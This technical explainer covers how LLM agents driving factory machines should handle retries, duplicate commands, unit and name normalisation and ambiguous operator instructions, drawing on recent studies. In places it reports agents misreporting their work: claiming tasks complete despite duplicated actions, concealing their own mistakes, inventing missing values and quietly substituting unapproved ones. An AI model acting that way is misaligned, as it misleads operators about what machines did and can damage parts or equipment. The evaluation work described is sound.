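Li proved that this method carries out each action exactly once, provided that the service never runs a request with the same number twice and can resume a half-finished batch. In the experiment, only a few of the services accepted keys at first. After Li changed the rest to accept them, agents used keys in 98 percent of runs with faults. Across four models, duplicates fell from 61 to 9 percent for requests still in progress. They fell from 74 to 7 percent when the network delivered a request twice, which an agent cannot detect because it receives an ordinary success message.

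Most of the remaining duplicates for requests in progress occurred because the agent had sent its first attempt without a key. In two cases, it made up a new key for the retry. None of the 432 repeats that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The harness, not the model, should therefore create and store the keys.

Whether a command is safe to repeat also depends on how the key that identifies it is created. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), Mansoor, Phadke and Rana compute the key from the agent, the action, its arguments and a time window. In a factory, if two identical doses were intended within one window, both would get the same key, and the controller would skip the second. A retry after the window had closed would get a new key and run again. Storing a separate number for each intended operation, and reusing it for retries,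 avoids both problems.

The PLC also has to store job numbers long enough to recognize repeated commands. IETF's *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (2025), a draft standard for web services, requires each service to publish its rules for keys, including any expiry. If the PLC loses its record of job 4711 in a power cut, it will treat a repeat as a new order. If only the MCP server stores the numbers, the PLC can't recognize a command that the server sends twice. If the drill stopped halfway, the job number prevents a repeated command from starting it again, but the hole remains unfinished.

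### Reading the state before repeating

An agent can also check whether the work has been done before sending the command again, if the machine reports enough information to tell. After sending "increase speed by 20", the agent can't tell from a speed of 120 whether the command took effect unless it recorded the earlier speed. For a drill, it could check a counter of finished holes, as long as the counter is correct.

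Li proved that checking alone cannot always prevent duplicates. Suppose the network has either lost a command for good or queued it to run in ten minutes. Until then, every reading is the same either way. An agent that repeats the command within those ten minutes gets the right result if the original was lost, but a duplicate if it was queued. An agent that never repeats the command leaves the work undone if the original was lost.

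Waiting before checking whether a command ran makes it safe to repeat only if someone knows the longest possible delay. When requests took 90 seconds to finish, software that waited 120 seconds before checking got 99 percent of runs right. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour got only 84 percent right. A machine builder may be able to state a limit for a drilling cycle, but that limit has to include any time the command spends in a queue. The controller could enforce the limit by discarding commands that are too old.

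A status reading that lags behind the real state can do more harm than no reading. In Li's experiment, the strongest models duplicated about 30 percent of unprotected actions when they could read back the result and 13 percent when they could not. Without a way to check, they usually asked a human operator. Similarly, when protective software notified GPT-6 Sol that it would check before any repeat, the model asked for help less often, and its duplication rate for requests in progress rose from 50 to 71 percent.

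### Rejecting a second start

Even without a job number, the state machine inside a skill gives some protection against repeated commands. While the drill is in its "running" state, the controller can reject another start command. This covers the period before the counter of finished holes changes.

Once a drill has finished and returned to "idle", a repeated start command can make it drill again. An engineer can reduce this risk by keeping the drill in a "complete" state until it receives a separate reset, for example after somebody removes the part. This doesn't help if the agent can send the reset itself, because it may respond to a rejected command by resetting the drill and trying again. A delayed command can also arrive after a legitimate reset and start drilling the next part. Preventing this requires a job number or an age limit on commands.

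### Handles for long-running operations

A coating run can last far longer than software normally waits for a reply. MCP now has a way to deal with this, called Tasks, which became an official extension in the July 2026 Model Context Protocol release. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a server can respond immediately with a handle, which is an identifier for the running job. A drill's reply might look like this:

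```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "task",
    "taskId": "786512e2-9e0d-44bd-8f29-789f320fe840",
    "status": "working",
    "statusMessage": "Drilling hole 3 of 8.",
    "createdAt": "2026-12-05T10:30:00Z",
    "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-12-05T10:30:00Z",
    "ttlMs": 3600000,
    "pollIntervalMs": 5000
  }
}
```

The client then checks the status every few seconds with `tasks/get`, which is safe to repeat because it only reads. If the connection fails during drilling, the client can check again later with the same handle.

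The extension has several gaps for machine work:

- The reply containing the handle may itself go missing. The client cannot then look the job up, because the designers removed the call that listed tasks. According to the accepted Model Context Protocol proposal, servers often had no reliable way to tell which tasks belonged to which caller.
- `tasks/cancel` is only a request. The server has to acknowledge it but does not have to stop the work, so it is no substitute for a stop button.
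- The status "completed" includes tool calls that returned an error. The client still has to read the `isError` flag.
- The server may delete a task after its time limit, which is one hour in the example.
- Tasks are optional, and a server can use them only with clients that support them.

Splitting the operation into two tools would deal with the missing handle. `create_job` would return a job number without moving anything, and `start_job` would run the job with that number at most once. If the reply from `create_job` were lost, the agent could safely create another job and leave the old one unused. Model Context Protocol's guidance on tools uses the same pattern for a shopping basket, and suggests that a model can recover from an expired handle by creating a new one. That is fine for a basket, but replacing an expired drilling job could repeat work that was already finished, so the error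 message should tell the agent to have the part checked first.

### How much does duplicate protection help?

An agent that performs well under normal conditions may still recover badly from a fault. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference by running each task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault. In the main experiment, the requested change went through but the confirmation did not arrive. The tasks were 12 workflows in simulated business software, such as renewing a subscription or sending a bank transfer, and the models were two small versions of Llama.

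The agent completed 2,406 of 2,880 normal runs, an ordinary success rate of 83.5 percent. When the fault occurred, it completed 46.7 percent of those 2,406 tasks with nothing missing and nothing done twice. This recovery success rate excludes tasks that the agent failed under normal conditions.

With blind repetition, recovery was 42.8 percent, and 53.3 percent of runs with a fault contained a duplicate. Adding a key to every request raised recovery to 53.5 percent, but the improvement was not statistically clear because only three of the 12 workflows used services that checked the keys. When Sah and colleagues made every service check them, in tests with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, recovery rose from 33.2 to 97.2 percent, with no duplicates in 960 runs. Each run followed a fixed recovery method, so the low figures partly reflect that method rather than the model's own judgement.

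The moment of the fault made a large difference. These are the recovery rates of the two newer models on the four workflows that could fail partway through, with key checks only where the original services had them:

| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat blindly | 77.2% | 0.0% | 43.1% |
| Repeat with a key | 77.4% | 0.0% | 46.0% |
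| Check, then repeat | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

A drill that stops partway through a hole is most like the cases in the middle column. All the successes there came from one workflow, in which the agent could see what was already in place and continue from it. In another workflow, the interrupted operation left a lock file that blocked every later attempt. Sah and colleagues conclude that an agent that can see the system's state also needs a permitted way to repair it.

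### When the work cannot be undone

In business software, an agent can often correct for a repeated command with a second action, such as refunding a duplicate payment. Engineers call this compensation. It is rarely possible in physical work, because no command can restore metal cut from a part or separate two mixed chemicals. Even moving a part back to its original position may fail if another part is now there.

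After a bad operation, a factory can also rework the part or scrap it. Rework means doing more work on the part until it is acceptable, such as widening an undersized hole. If rework is impossible or too expensive, the part becomes scrap, and the agent has to record this so that no later step uses it. Both decisions depend on the part's condition, so the machine should first go to a safe state, in which it can do no further damage. For a drill, this might mean retracting the tool, stopping the spindle and keeping the part clamped until a technician has inspected it.

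The safe state depends on the process. Stopping a conveyor is usually harmless, but stopping a mixer may let its contents set inside the tank. Engineers should therefore program and test the sequence for reaching the safe state in the PLC, so that the agent only has to request it. They should not rely on the model to be more careful with irreversible steps. In uncertain cases, the agents Li tested repeated irreversible actions without checking 9.6 percent of the time and reversible ones 6.3 percent of the time, a difference too small to be statistically clear.

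### Do agents repair their own mistakes and report them?

Sometimes the machine works correctly but the agent gives it the wrong command. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 mistakes that agents had made in simulated customer-service, office and personal-app tasks. It restored the situation just after each mistake and had 12 models continue from there, for 5,760 runs. Most models were therefore dealing with a mistake that another model had made.

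An agent recovered completely if it corrected its mistake, finished the task and left protected data intact. In the customer-service tasks, it also had to tell the user about the mistake. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recovered completely in 16 percent of runs without help and 27 percent with a repair plan. Across all models, the rates were 2 and 5 percent. Telling a model only that it had made a mistake, or where the mistake was, made little difference for most models.

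Some of the mistakes had no known fix, which lowers these rates. Dokme and colleagues traced 30 of the original runs step by step, and in nine they could identify the exact step that made recovery impossible. In all nine, that step was the mistake itself. A misplaced hole often can't be fixed either, so checking before drilling is more valuable than any recovery method afterward.

In 40 of the 84 successful runs on the personal-app tasks, the agent finished the task but left the original mistake in place. Some of these mistakes were duplicate payments.

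Agents also often failed to report their mistakes. Without a repair plan, GPT-6.1 Sol told the user about its mistakes in 74 percent of its customer-service runs, but no other model did so in more than 6 percent. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b told the user in 61 percent of its runs but corrected none of the mistakes. Similarly, Li found that the agent reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the runs that contained a duplicate. An operator who wants to know whether a machine did a job twice should therefore check the controller's job records as well as the agent's report.

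## How should an input the machine does not accept be turned into one it does?

A machine accepts only the names, units and values its programmers included, but operators order parts in their own words. Suppose a spindle-speed tool has entries for the material "stainless" and for drills of 8, 10 and 12 mm. If the tool compares text exactly, it will reject an operator's entry of "stainless steel", "0.8 cm" or "8.3 mm".

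Input normalisation means turning what a person said into the exact name, unit and value that a tool accepts. Some small edits are harmless, but others change the part. Converting 0.8 cm to 8 mm does not change the part. Reading "stainless steel" as "stainless" is right only if both names mean the same material. Drilling an 8 mm hole when the person asked for 8.3 mm produces a different part.

### Form, name and value

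| What changes | Example | Can software do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The form: unit, spelling or number format | 0.8 cm becomes 8 mm | Yes, if the original has only one reading |
| The name: a person's term becomes a listed one | "stainless steel" becomes "stainless" | Only if exactly one entry fits |
| The value: a supported value replaces an unsupported one | An 8.3 mm hole becomes an 8 mm hole | No, a person has to approve it |

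Changing an input's form has one right answer, which software can calculate, unless part of the input is missing. A diameter of "0.25" with no unit could be in millimetres or inches, and choosing between them means guessing what the operator meant. Software can also misread number formats. A German operator who types "8,3" means 8.3, but software that drops the comma as a thousands separator will read 83.

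Whether a name match is safe depends on what else is on the list. "Stainless steel" contains both "stainless" and "steel", so if the table lists both, software that searches the operator's text for a listed name finds two entries, which may need different cutting speeds. A match can also stop being unique later, for example when an engineer replaces "stainless" with two separate grades. In either case, the server should return both names and let the operator choose, because choosing correctly requires someone who can identify the material in the clamp.

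Replacing a value changes the product, so a person needs to approve it, but they can do so in advance. If the drawing allows any hole diameter from 8.0 to 8.4 mm, the designer has already accepted 8 mm, and software can check that the new value is within the tolerance. If the drawing gives no tolerance, the intended bolt may not fit the changed hole.

Models sometimes replace values without approval. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave language models ordinary search tasks on live commercial web services. One service described its field for a car's condition as "used or new". When the task was to find certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts, although the service also accepted a code for certified cars. The search returned 21 plausible results but wasn't limited to certified cars. Li and colleagues call this a "semantic downgrade", and a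 schema check can't detect it because "used" is a valid value.

Ordinary software can also turn an unsupported input into a supported one. *AgentAM* (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, 2026) connected Claude Opus 4.5 to software that predicts how a laser metal printer will behave. If a request was outside the prediction software's range, the server used the nearest limit and reported the change. In all 50 such runs, the agent told the user which values it had used. This substitution is acceptable for a prediction, which the user can ignore, but a real printer following the same rule would make a part with settings that nobody ordered.

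In 8 of those 50 runs, the agent also made up a permitted range. The tool had returned the replacement value but not the range. After the researchers added the range to the tool's output, the agent stated it correctly in all 50 runs.

### Calculating the spindle speed

The drilling cell shows how far a wrong match can carry. In each revolution, the outer edge of a drill travels one circumference, or π·d, where d is the diameter in millimetres. At n revolutions per minute, the edge therefore covers π·d·n millimetres a minute. Machinists choose a cutting speed v in metres per minute to suit the material, and solving for n gives:

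n = 1000·v / (π·d)

The cutting speeds in this table are illustrative, since real speeds depend on the drill, the alloy and the coolant. The lower speed represents a hard material such as stainless steel, and the higher one a soft material such as aluminium.

| Situation | d (mm) | v (m/min) | n (rev/min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mm drill, right material | 8 | 15 | 597 |
| 8 mm drill, wrong material | 8 | 100 | 3,979 |
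| Quarter-inch drill, converted correctly | 6.35 | 15 | 752 |
| Quarter-inch drill, entered as 0.25 mm | 0.25 | 15 | 19,099 |
| 8.3 mm drill, right material | 8.3 | 15 | 575 |

Matching an input to the wrong material makes the drill turn almost seven times too fast. Entering inches as millimetres makes it turn 25.4 times too fast, but this error is easier to catch. On a spindle limited to 6,000 revolutions per minute, a range check would reject the 19,099 caused by the unit error but accept the 3,979 caused by the wrong material.

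A range check doesn't catch every unit error. A one-inch drill should turn at about 188 revolutions per minute, but if its diameter is entered as 1 mm, the calculated speed would be 4,775. The check would accept both values, because the speed is within the spindle's limit and 1 mm is a plausible drill size.

The last row shows that the same replacement can be harmless in one tool and harmful in another. The right speed for an 8.3 mm drill is less than 4 percent below the speed for an 8 mm drill, so using the table's 8 mm entry would probably do no damage. The replacement becomes harmful if the agent also passes 8 mm to the drill. A tool that calculates the speed from the formula avoids this because it accepts 8.3 mm.

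### Should the model convert the units?

A strong model usually converts clearly stated units correctly. In 75 runs by Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, the request gave a value in another form, such as metres per second or kilowatts, and the agent passed the right number to the tool every time. It did worse with approximate language. In three of five runs, it converted "a bit over a meter a second" to 1,000 mm/s, which is exactly one metre a second.

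Some other models are less reliable. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) rewrote word problems to change the notation but not the quantities. Mistral Small 4 answered 98.0 percent of the original problems correctly, but only 69.9 percent when the quantities were in smaller units, such as centimetres instead of metres. In 265 cases, its answer was wrong by an exact power of ten. The other four systems, two of which were versions of the same model, lost at most 2.6 percentage points. A factory that replaces its model should therefore test unit handling again, even if the new model scores better on everything else.

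Part of the explanation may be that models don't always put two quantities on the same scale before comparing them. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) reports that separate cues from the number and the unit fit a model's preferences better than a common scale does. Accuracy also fell when the two quantities were close together. That is a weakness when checking an input against a machine's limits, because the hard cases are just above or below them.

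Models also don't reliably notice a unit error that is already in their reasoning. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested this by inserting altered steps into partly worked solutions. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that a step was in seconds instead of minutes and corrected it, but models often carried unit errors through to the answer without comment.

The largest errors can occur when the model and the code share the work of conversion. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a system that reads values from physics papers. One paper plotted the square of a quantity, so the system had to take a square root. Sometimes both the model and the code took it, and sometimes neither did. Either mistake put the result off by about eight powers of ten, even though the model had read the plotted value correctly. The developers then had the model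 return the plotted value and state which quantity it represented, and had the code do the conversion. This reduced the error to about 10 percent.

A drilling tool can follow the same rule by accepting the number and the unit separately:

```json
"diameter": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "value": { "type": "number" },
    "unit": { "type": "string", "enum": ["mm", "in", "not_stated"] }
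  },
  "required": ["value", "unit"]
}
```

The keyword `enum` limits an argument, such as the unit of a measurement, to a fixed list of values. For a quarter-inch drill, the model sends 0.25 and "in", and the server multiplies by 25.4 exactly once to get millimetres. If the operator left out the unit, the model can send "not_stated" instead of guessing, and the server can return a request for the unit.

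The model may still convert the number itself and then label it with the wrong unit, so the code should also check that the value is plausible for its unit. The dark matter system checks each value against the range expected for the declared quantity. Without such a check, conversion code can accept an implausible value. In *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (2026), ordinary code read an album's length of "2000" as 2,000 minutes, although the figure was almost certainly in seconds.

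### How often do models send wrong or invented values?

*Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) is the most detailed study of where bad tool arguments come from. It began with 600 runs for each of four models, all now old. It then changed the input in 15 ways, one at a time, and compared the new arguments with the original ones. Six changes affected the tool's documentation, four the user's request and five the results that tools returned.

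They sorted the failures into five types:

- Missing information: the model leaves out an argument that the task needs.
- Redundant information: the model sets an optional argument that the user never mentioned.
- Hallucinated name: the model uses an argument that the tool does not have.
- Task deviation: the value does not match what the user wanted.
- Specification mismatch: the value has the wrong type, range or format for the tool.

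The two most damaging changes, by far, were removing a value from the user's request and giving an argument the wrong data type in the documentation.

| Model | Task deviation after a value was removed from the request | Specification mismatch after a wrong data type |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58–59% | 23% |
| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 42–44% | 21% |

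When a value was missing, the models often made one up so that they could call the tool. The call could then succeed with the wrong content. In an example from the paper, a tool needs a two-letter region code and the user asks about Australia. An agent that sends "Australia" gets an error. If it then tries "US", the tool works but returns results for the wrong country. The correct input is "AU", which still means Australia but is in the format the tool accepts.

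These percentages overstate the effect of the changes for some models. When Xiong and colleagues changed only the capitalisation of names in a tool's results, GPT-4o mini's arguments deviated from the task in 20 percent of runs, compared with under 1 percent for ToolLLaMA-v2. Some of GPT-4o mini's deviations are therefore probably ordinary variation between runs, but removing a value raised its rate to about 51 percent. The rate of invented argument names stayed below 4 percent whatever the researchers changed, so they attribute that failure to the models and not to the input.

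Newer models still invent missing values. In *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) tested nine openly available models that can run on a local computer, using 157 tools for medical imaging and biology. Between 5.5 and 19.7 percent of the models' calls contained at least one invented value, usually a setting the user had never stated. Another 174 requests left out a value the tool required. The agent invented that value in up to 62.1 percent of these requests, depending on the model, and the most accurate set-up did so in 27.6 percent. The study did not test the larger models that companies run on their own servers.

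Tzanis and Klontzas built an alternative that cannot invent a value. Ordinary code collects every candidate value from the request and the tool's schema, including values converted to other units by fixed rules. A specialised model then chooses among the candidates, which always include "not specified". If a required value is missing, the code sends the user a fixed message requesting it. The same input gives the same result on the same hardware and software, and a reviewer can replay each choice.

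These agents invented none of the 33,945 values they sent. The best one handled 93.9 percent of requests fully correctly, compared with 91.3 percent for the best ordinary agent. But each agent filled the gap in two to six of the 174 incomplete requests with a value that the request gave for something else. In a drilling order, that could mean using the depth of a hole as its diameter.

### Where should the correction happen?

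An engineer can put the correction in five places, which differ in who can check the result and whether the same input is always handled the same way.

| Place | Who can check it | Same every time? |
|---|---|---|
| A list of valid parameters in the prompt | Anyone can read the list, but no software enforces it | No, the model may choose differently in another run |
| A fixed list of allowed values in the tool's schema | An engineer reviews the list, and software rejects anything outside it | The rejection is, but the model's choice from the list may vary |
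| An alias table in the server | An engineer reviews every entry | Yes, until somebody edits the table |
| A calculation tool | A tester compares its output with known answers | Yes, for the same arguments |
| The model's own repair after an error | Somebody has to read the log, usually after the machine has acted | No |

#### Lists in the prompt and the schema

A written list of accepted terms helps, provided it is complete. In the *SilentProbe* experiment, one search service accepted 18 terms in its department field, but the field's description gave only an example, "e.g. 'executive'". Twelve models made 88 attempts to use the field, and all of them failed because the models chose reasonable words that the service did not accept. The descriptions of two other fields gave most or all of the accepted terms, and only 9 of 178 attempts failed.

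When Li and colleagues moved the department terms into the schema as a fixed list, failures fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. The service accepted the terms, but some models may still have chosen the wrong department. Putting the list in the schema rather than the prompt also lets software reject any value not on the list and name the permitted ones. The researchers are affiliated with a company that does this kind of checking, and they ran the tests on its platform, but the tests compared the same services with and without the list.

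*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) reports a similar effect with factory data. Chethan, who works at the engineering company Siemens, asked Qwen3-32B 72 questions about simulated factories. When the tools accepted any text, the model invented 43 percent of the identifiers it used. For example, it asked for faults at station "BOND-1", when the bonding station's identifier was "S4". The database returned nothing, and the model reported excellent quality at the station that had the most faults that week. When the tools accepted only identifiers from a list, the model invented none.

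Chethan's lists also came with a description of each station, which was necessary because the code "S4" alone doesn't indicate bonding. A tool description for a drilling cell should likewise explain its material names, for example by stating which grades "stainless" covers.

A valid value can still be wrong, and forcing the format may make a small model less accurate. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on creating calendar entries. All of its calls were valid, whether written instructions requested the format or software enforced the schema. But enforcing the schema lowered the share of correct calls by 43.5 percentage points, to 48 percent. Every failure included a wrong duration.

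#### Alias tables

An alias table lists the names that people use alongside the one that the tool accepts:

```python
MATERIAL_ALIASES = {
    "stainless": "stainless",
    "stainless steel": "stainless",
    "inox": "stainless",
}
```

The server should try the safest match first. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a working system that does this to link different names for the same AI model. It looks for an exact match, then ignores capital letters and separators, and finally removes endings that appear on a short list. The developers kept the list short so that the system would not merge different models with similar names. Removing endings needs even more care with materials, because the ending of a material's name may be its grade.

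Factories need a table of aliases for machines as well as materials. In Chethan's example, one temperature sensor is "TT-4201" to the process engineers, "%IW64" in the PLC program and "ReflowZone4" in the production software. Without a table connecting these names, an agent may treat them as three different sensors.

A wrong entry in an alias table causes the same mistake every time, while a model might make a mistake only occasionally. But an engineer can find the wrong entry by reading the table, and correcting it once fixes every later order that uses it.

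Language models are useful for drafting these tables. In the data-integration study, GPT-5.2 matched product data to lists of standard terms, for example changing "PS4" to "PlayStation 4", and covered far more columns than the human engineers did. When no standard term fit, it kept the original value. A drilling tool should reject such a value instead of passing it on.

#### Repair after an error

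The Hamburg agent's repair of "stainless steel" worked because the accepted name was close to the operator's wording. When the accepted term is less similar, repeated guesses may never find it. In the *SilentProbe* tests, models that received no results for "information security" then tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the accepted term was "it". Agents tried a different value in 11 of the 94 runs that ended without results, and none of those 11 runs recovered.

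Very small models may resend a faulty call unchanged. In one run in *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters correctly converted 88 km to miles but failed to save the result. It sent the same faulty call several times and later pasted the error message into the call as an extra argument.

Even if the error lists the permitted names, the model has to decide whether "stainless steel" and "stainless" are the same thing. That decision should be made once, checked by an engineer, and recorded in the alias table. The log of successful repairs is a good source of new entries. Unsupported diameters should never be added, because an entry that turns 8.3 mm into 8 mm would silently change every later 8.3 mm order.

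### Do language models make formal machine descriptions unnecessary?

Alias tables and lists of allowed values are small formal descriptions. Engineers also write larger ones, called capability models, as ontologies that define the inputs, outputs and conditions of each function. In their drilling paper, Vieira da Silva and colleagues suggest that capability models "may become less necessary in the future" because language models can infer what a function does from its code and comments. Their design puts even an argument's units in a comment.

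The argument is somewhat persuasive. Ontologies take effort to write, no engineer can anticipate every variation like "stainless steel", and an out-of-date ontology can mislead as badly as a vague comment.

Software does not enforce a unit written in a comment. If the model sends 0.25 for a quarter-inch drill, the tool still receives a valid number. The experiment also relied on more formal structure than its conclusion suggests. The lookup could reject "stainless steel" only because somebody had written a fixed table of materials and diameters, and without that rejection the model could not have repaired the call.

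Defenders of formal models can point to a way to reduce the work of building them. *From Capability Models to Automated Planning* (Nabizada, Wirt and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that automatically turns machine descriptions into planning problems, so an engineer does not have to learn a planning language. Two of the drilling paper's three researchers also worked on this paper. The program uses the Asset Administration Shell, an industry standard for machine descriptions that software can read. In the description of a conveyor, a carrier can move only if it is loaded, the two belts connect and the next belt is free. A planning program then searches for the shortest sequence of steps that satisfies every condition.

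Unlike comments, this method makes the planner apply the conditions to every step, including conditions that connect two machines, and lets an engineer trace each condition back to its machine description when a plan looks wrong. Nabizada and colleagues argue that planning problems written by language models lack this traceability. However, somebody still has to write a structured description of every component. The case study by Nabizada and colleagues compared four layouts of a training factory entirely on a computer, so it shows that the method produces plans but doesn't test whether the descriptions match real machines.

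Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff (2026) write in *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* that "purely LLM-based planning remains unsuitable for many industrial use cases". Their system uses a language model to interpret the operator's request and explain the result, while a formal solver does the planning. If no plan exists, the solver returns the conflicting conditions. The language model then proposes a change to the machine descriptions, which takes effect only if a person approves it.

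The system handled 21 of 23 test cases correctly. It answered nine of ten questions about the machines, solved all four solvable problems, proposed a specific repair for three of the four unsolvable ones, and found a workable plan in all five cases where conditions had changed. There were few test cases, but this division of work suits a request for an unsupported diameter well. The solver would establish that no available drill makes an 8.3 mm hole, the model could explain this and suggest alternatives, and a person would decide whether 8 mm was acceptable.

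Inputs still need careful normalisation even with formal planning. If a quarter of an inch reaches the solver as 0.25 mm, the solver may return a valid plan for a hole of the wrong size.

It is less clear how much formal description a factory needs beyond lists, limits and aliases. Chethan's factory descriptions each ran to 700 to 770 lines and covered station names, fault codes, certificates and inspection plans. Chethan estimates that writing one takes four to eight hours, plus one to three days of research, but most of the factories had only six stations. Chethan concedes that plain lists of allowed values would probably have prevented most of the invented identifiers. The experiment did not test such lists on their own, and neither planning study compared a formal planner with an agent that had well-written tool descriptions on the same orders.

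## When should the agent ask rather than act on an unclear instruction?

A machine can accept a value that the operator never meant. Suppose a motor is running at 100 revolutions per minute and the operator says "drop speed 5". The agent could lower the speed by 5, to 95, or set it to 5. Both speeds are valid, so neither produces an error. The schema checks and alias tables that stop unsupported inputs won't catch a wrong choice either. The agent has to choose an interpretation or ask the operator.

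### What can be unclear about an instruction

| What is unclear | Example | Possible readings | What might settle it without a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | "Start the cleaning," with two coating machines in the hall | Machine 1 or machine 2 | Only one of them is idle |
| The verb | "Drop speed 5" | By 5 or to 5 | The motor is already at 5, so "to 5" would change nothing |
| The scale | "Run it 20% faster" | 20% of the current speed or of the maximum | A written rule for the whole site |
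| A missing value | "Drill the hole" | Any diameter | The work order gives the diameter |
| A conflict with the machine's state | "Start drilling" while the clamp is open | Close the clamp first, or wait because the part isn't ready | A sensor shows whether a part is in place |

The agent should try the last column first, because reading a sensor or a work order doesn't interrupt anybody.

Ambiguous percentages are easy to overlook because they look precise. If a nozzle moves at 40 mm/s and its maximum is 100 mm/s, "20% faster" means 48 mm/s if the percentage refers to the current speed and 60 mm/s if it refers to the maximum. With temperatures, the result also depends on the unit. Cutting 80 °C by 20% gives 64 °C, but making the same cut in Fahrenheit takes the oven from 176 °F to 140.8 °F, which is 60.4 °C.

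Software that only looks for ambiguous words would miss many cases where the agent should ask. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares people with language models in a task where an "architect" instructs a builder. Human builders usually asked about the aim of the task, such as which way round to place something, and their questions were only weakly related to ambiguous wording.

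### The Erlangen test

Hofmann and colleagues at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg ran their tests on a Siemens S7-1500 controller with four parameters: a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. GPT-5 Chat wrote the 50 commands, and the researchers reviewed them. Of these, 15 changed one parameter, 15 changed two, 10 changed three and 10 changed all four. A command counted as correct only if every parameter ended up with the right value.

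The five models had one tool to read a value, one to write a new value, and one to adjust a value by an amount or a percentage. GPT-5 mini got 49 commands right, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano got 48 each, and the two open models, gpt-oss 20B and Qwen3 32B, got 45 each. In total, 15 of the 250 commands failed. The researchers list 16 errors because GPT-5 made two on the same command.

| Error | Cases | Example |
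|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | 9 | Told to reduce the speed by 10, GPT-5 raised it by 10 |
| Tool run twice | 3 | Told to increase the speed by 20, Qwen3 32B raised it by 40 |
| Misread verb | 2 | Told "Drop motorspeed 5", GPT-5 nano set the speed to 5 |
| Misused tool | 1 | Told "Adjust motorspeed to 30", gpt-oss 20B raised the speed by 30 |
| Question to the operator | 1 | GPT-5 mini asked for confirmation |

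Most of these commands were clear to a person. "Reduce speed by 10", for example, has only one reading. Asking the operator would not have helped, because the model was not uncertain about what the command meant. The lost minus sign should be fixed with a better tool.

The adjusting tool was meant to do the arithmetic for the model. To lower a speed of 87 by 12 percent, the model passes −12 and "percent", and ordinary code calculates 76.56. But the model still has to turn "reduce" into a minus sign, the step that failed most often. An engineer could remove that step by replacing the tool with two, `increase` and `decrease`, which accept only positive amounts. The model would then match the verb in the instruction to a tool name. Hofmann and colleagues did not test this, and it would not resolve "drop speed 5", where the model has to choose between using `decrease` to lower the speed by 5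 and using `write` to set it to 5.

The agent may also have chosen the wrong tool because of its name. The operator said "adjust", which was also the word in the tool's name, but the writing tool was the correct one for setting a speed to 30. A name like `change_by` would be harder to confuse.

### What happens when a question counts as an error

All 15 failures occurred on ten of the 50 commands, four of them on command 48. Two models got a sign wrong on that command, and a third misread the verb. GPT-5 mini asked the operator to confirm its interpretation, and the researchers marked this as incorrect too. It was GPT-5 mini's only failure in the test.

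Under this scoring, a model earns a point for a correct guess but nothing for asking, so its best strategy is never to ask, however unsure it is. A factory that chose its model by such a score would favour one that guesses. The scoring is reasonable if every command is clear, because then a question only wastes the operator's time. Four of the five models didn't carry out command 48 correctly, so that command was at least hard.

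Newer tests score questions more fairly. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removes information from software and database tasks, then combines the share of the agent's questions that addressed a real gap and the share of gaps it asked about into one score. If a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions to find them all, it scores 10 percent on the first measure and 100 percent on the second. The harmonic mean, the usual way to combine them, is about 18 percent.

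The Erlangen results also come from a small test. Each model received each command once, and a score of 45 out of 50 could plausibly reflect a true rate from 79 to 96 percent. The commands were written by a model and typed, so they may be tidier than what operators say.

### From the test rig to the coating machine

Hofmann and colleagues then moved the design to their wire-coating machine. Its settings include the coating length, the application speed, the nozzle distance and two pressures. Each setting has four variables: a minimum, a maximum, the current value and an input, so the model can look up the permitted range before it writes an input.

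The researchers demonstrated a sequence of spoken commands to coat the wire, clean the nozzle, and coat again with a higher speed and a greater length. They report no accuracy test on this machine, and the 90 to 98 percent accuracy measured on the rig can't be assumed to apply here. The model was different (Qwen3-VL 8B, smaller than either open model in the rig test), most commands were in German, and speech recognition can introduce errors of its own, for example by confusing the words for 15 and 50, which sound alike in German as they do in English.

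### When is a question worth asking?

An agent should ask when the answer is expected to prevent a greater loss than the interruption causes. In the simplest case, the agent has a preferred reading that is wrong with probability p, a mistake causes a loss L, and a question causes a loss c. It should ask if p·L > c.

Suppose a question costs €1 of the operator's time. The other numbers here are also illustrative:

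| Situation | Chance of misreading | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Drop speed 5", motor running empty | 10% | €4 | €0.40 | Act |
| "Drop speed 5", motor turning a part | 10% | €60 | €6.00 | Ask |
| "Drop speed by 5", same part | 1% | €60 | €0.60 | Act |
| "Drop speed by 5", part worth far more | 1% | €5,000 | €50.00 | Ask |

The agent should act in the first row if it is 90 percent sure, but in the last row it should ask even if it is 99 percent sure. An instruction such as "ask if you are less than 95 percent confident" would wrongly make it ask in the first case and act in the second. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states formally that a fixed threshold is not guaranteed to be the best policy unless the other conditions stay the same.

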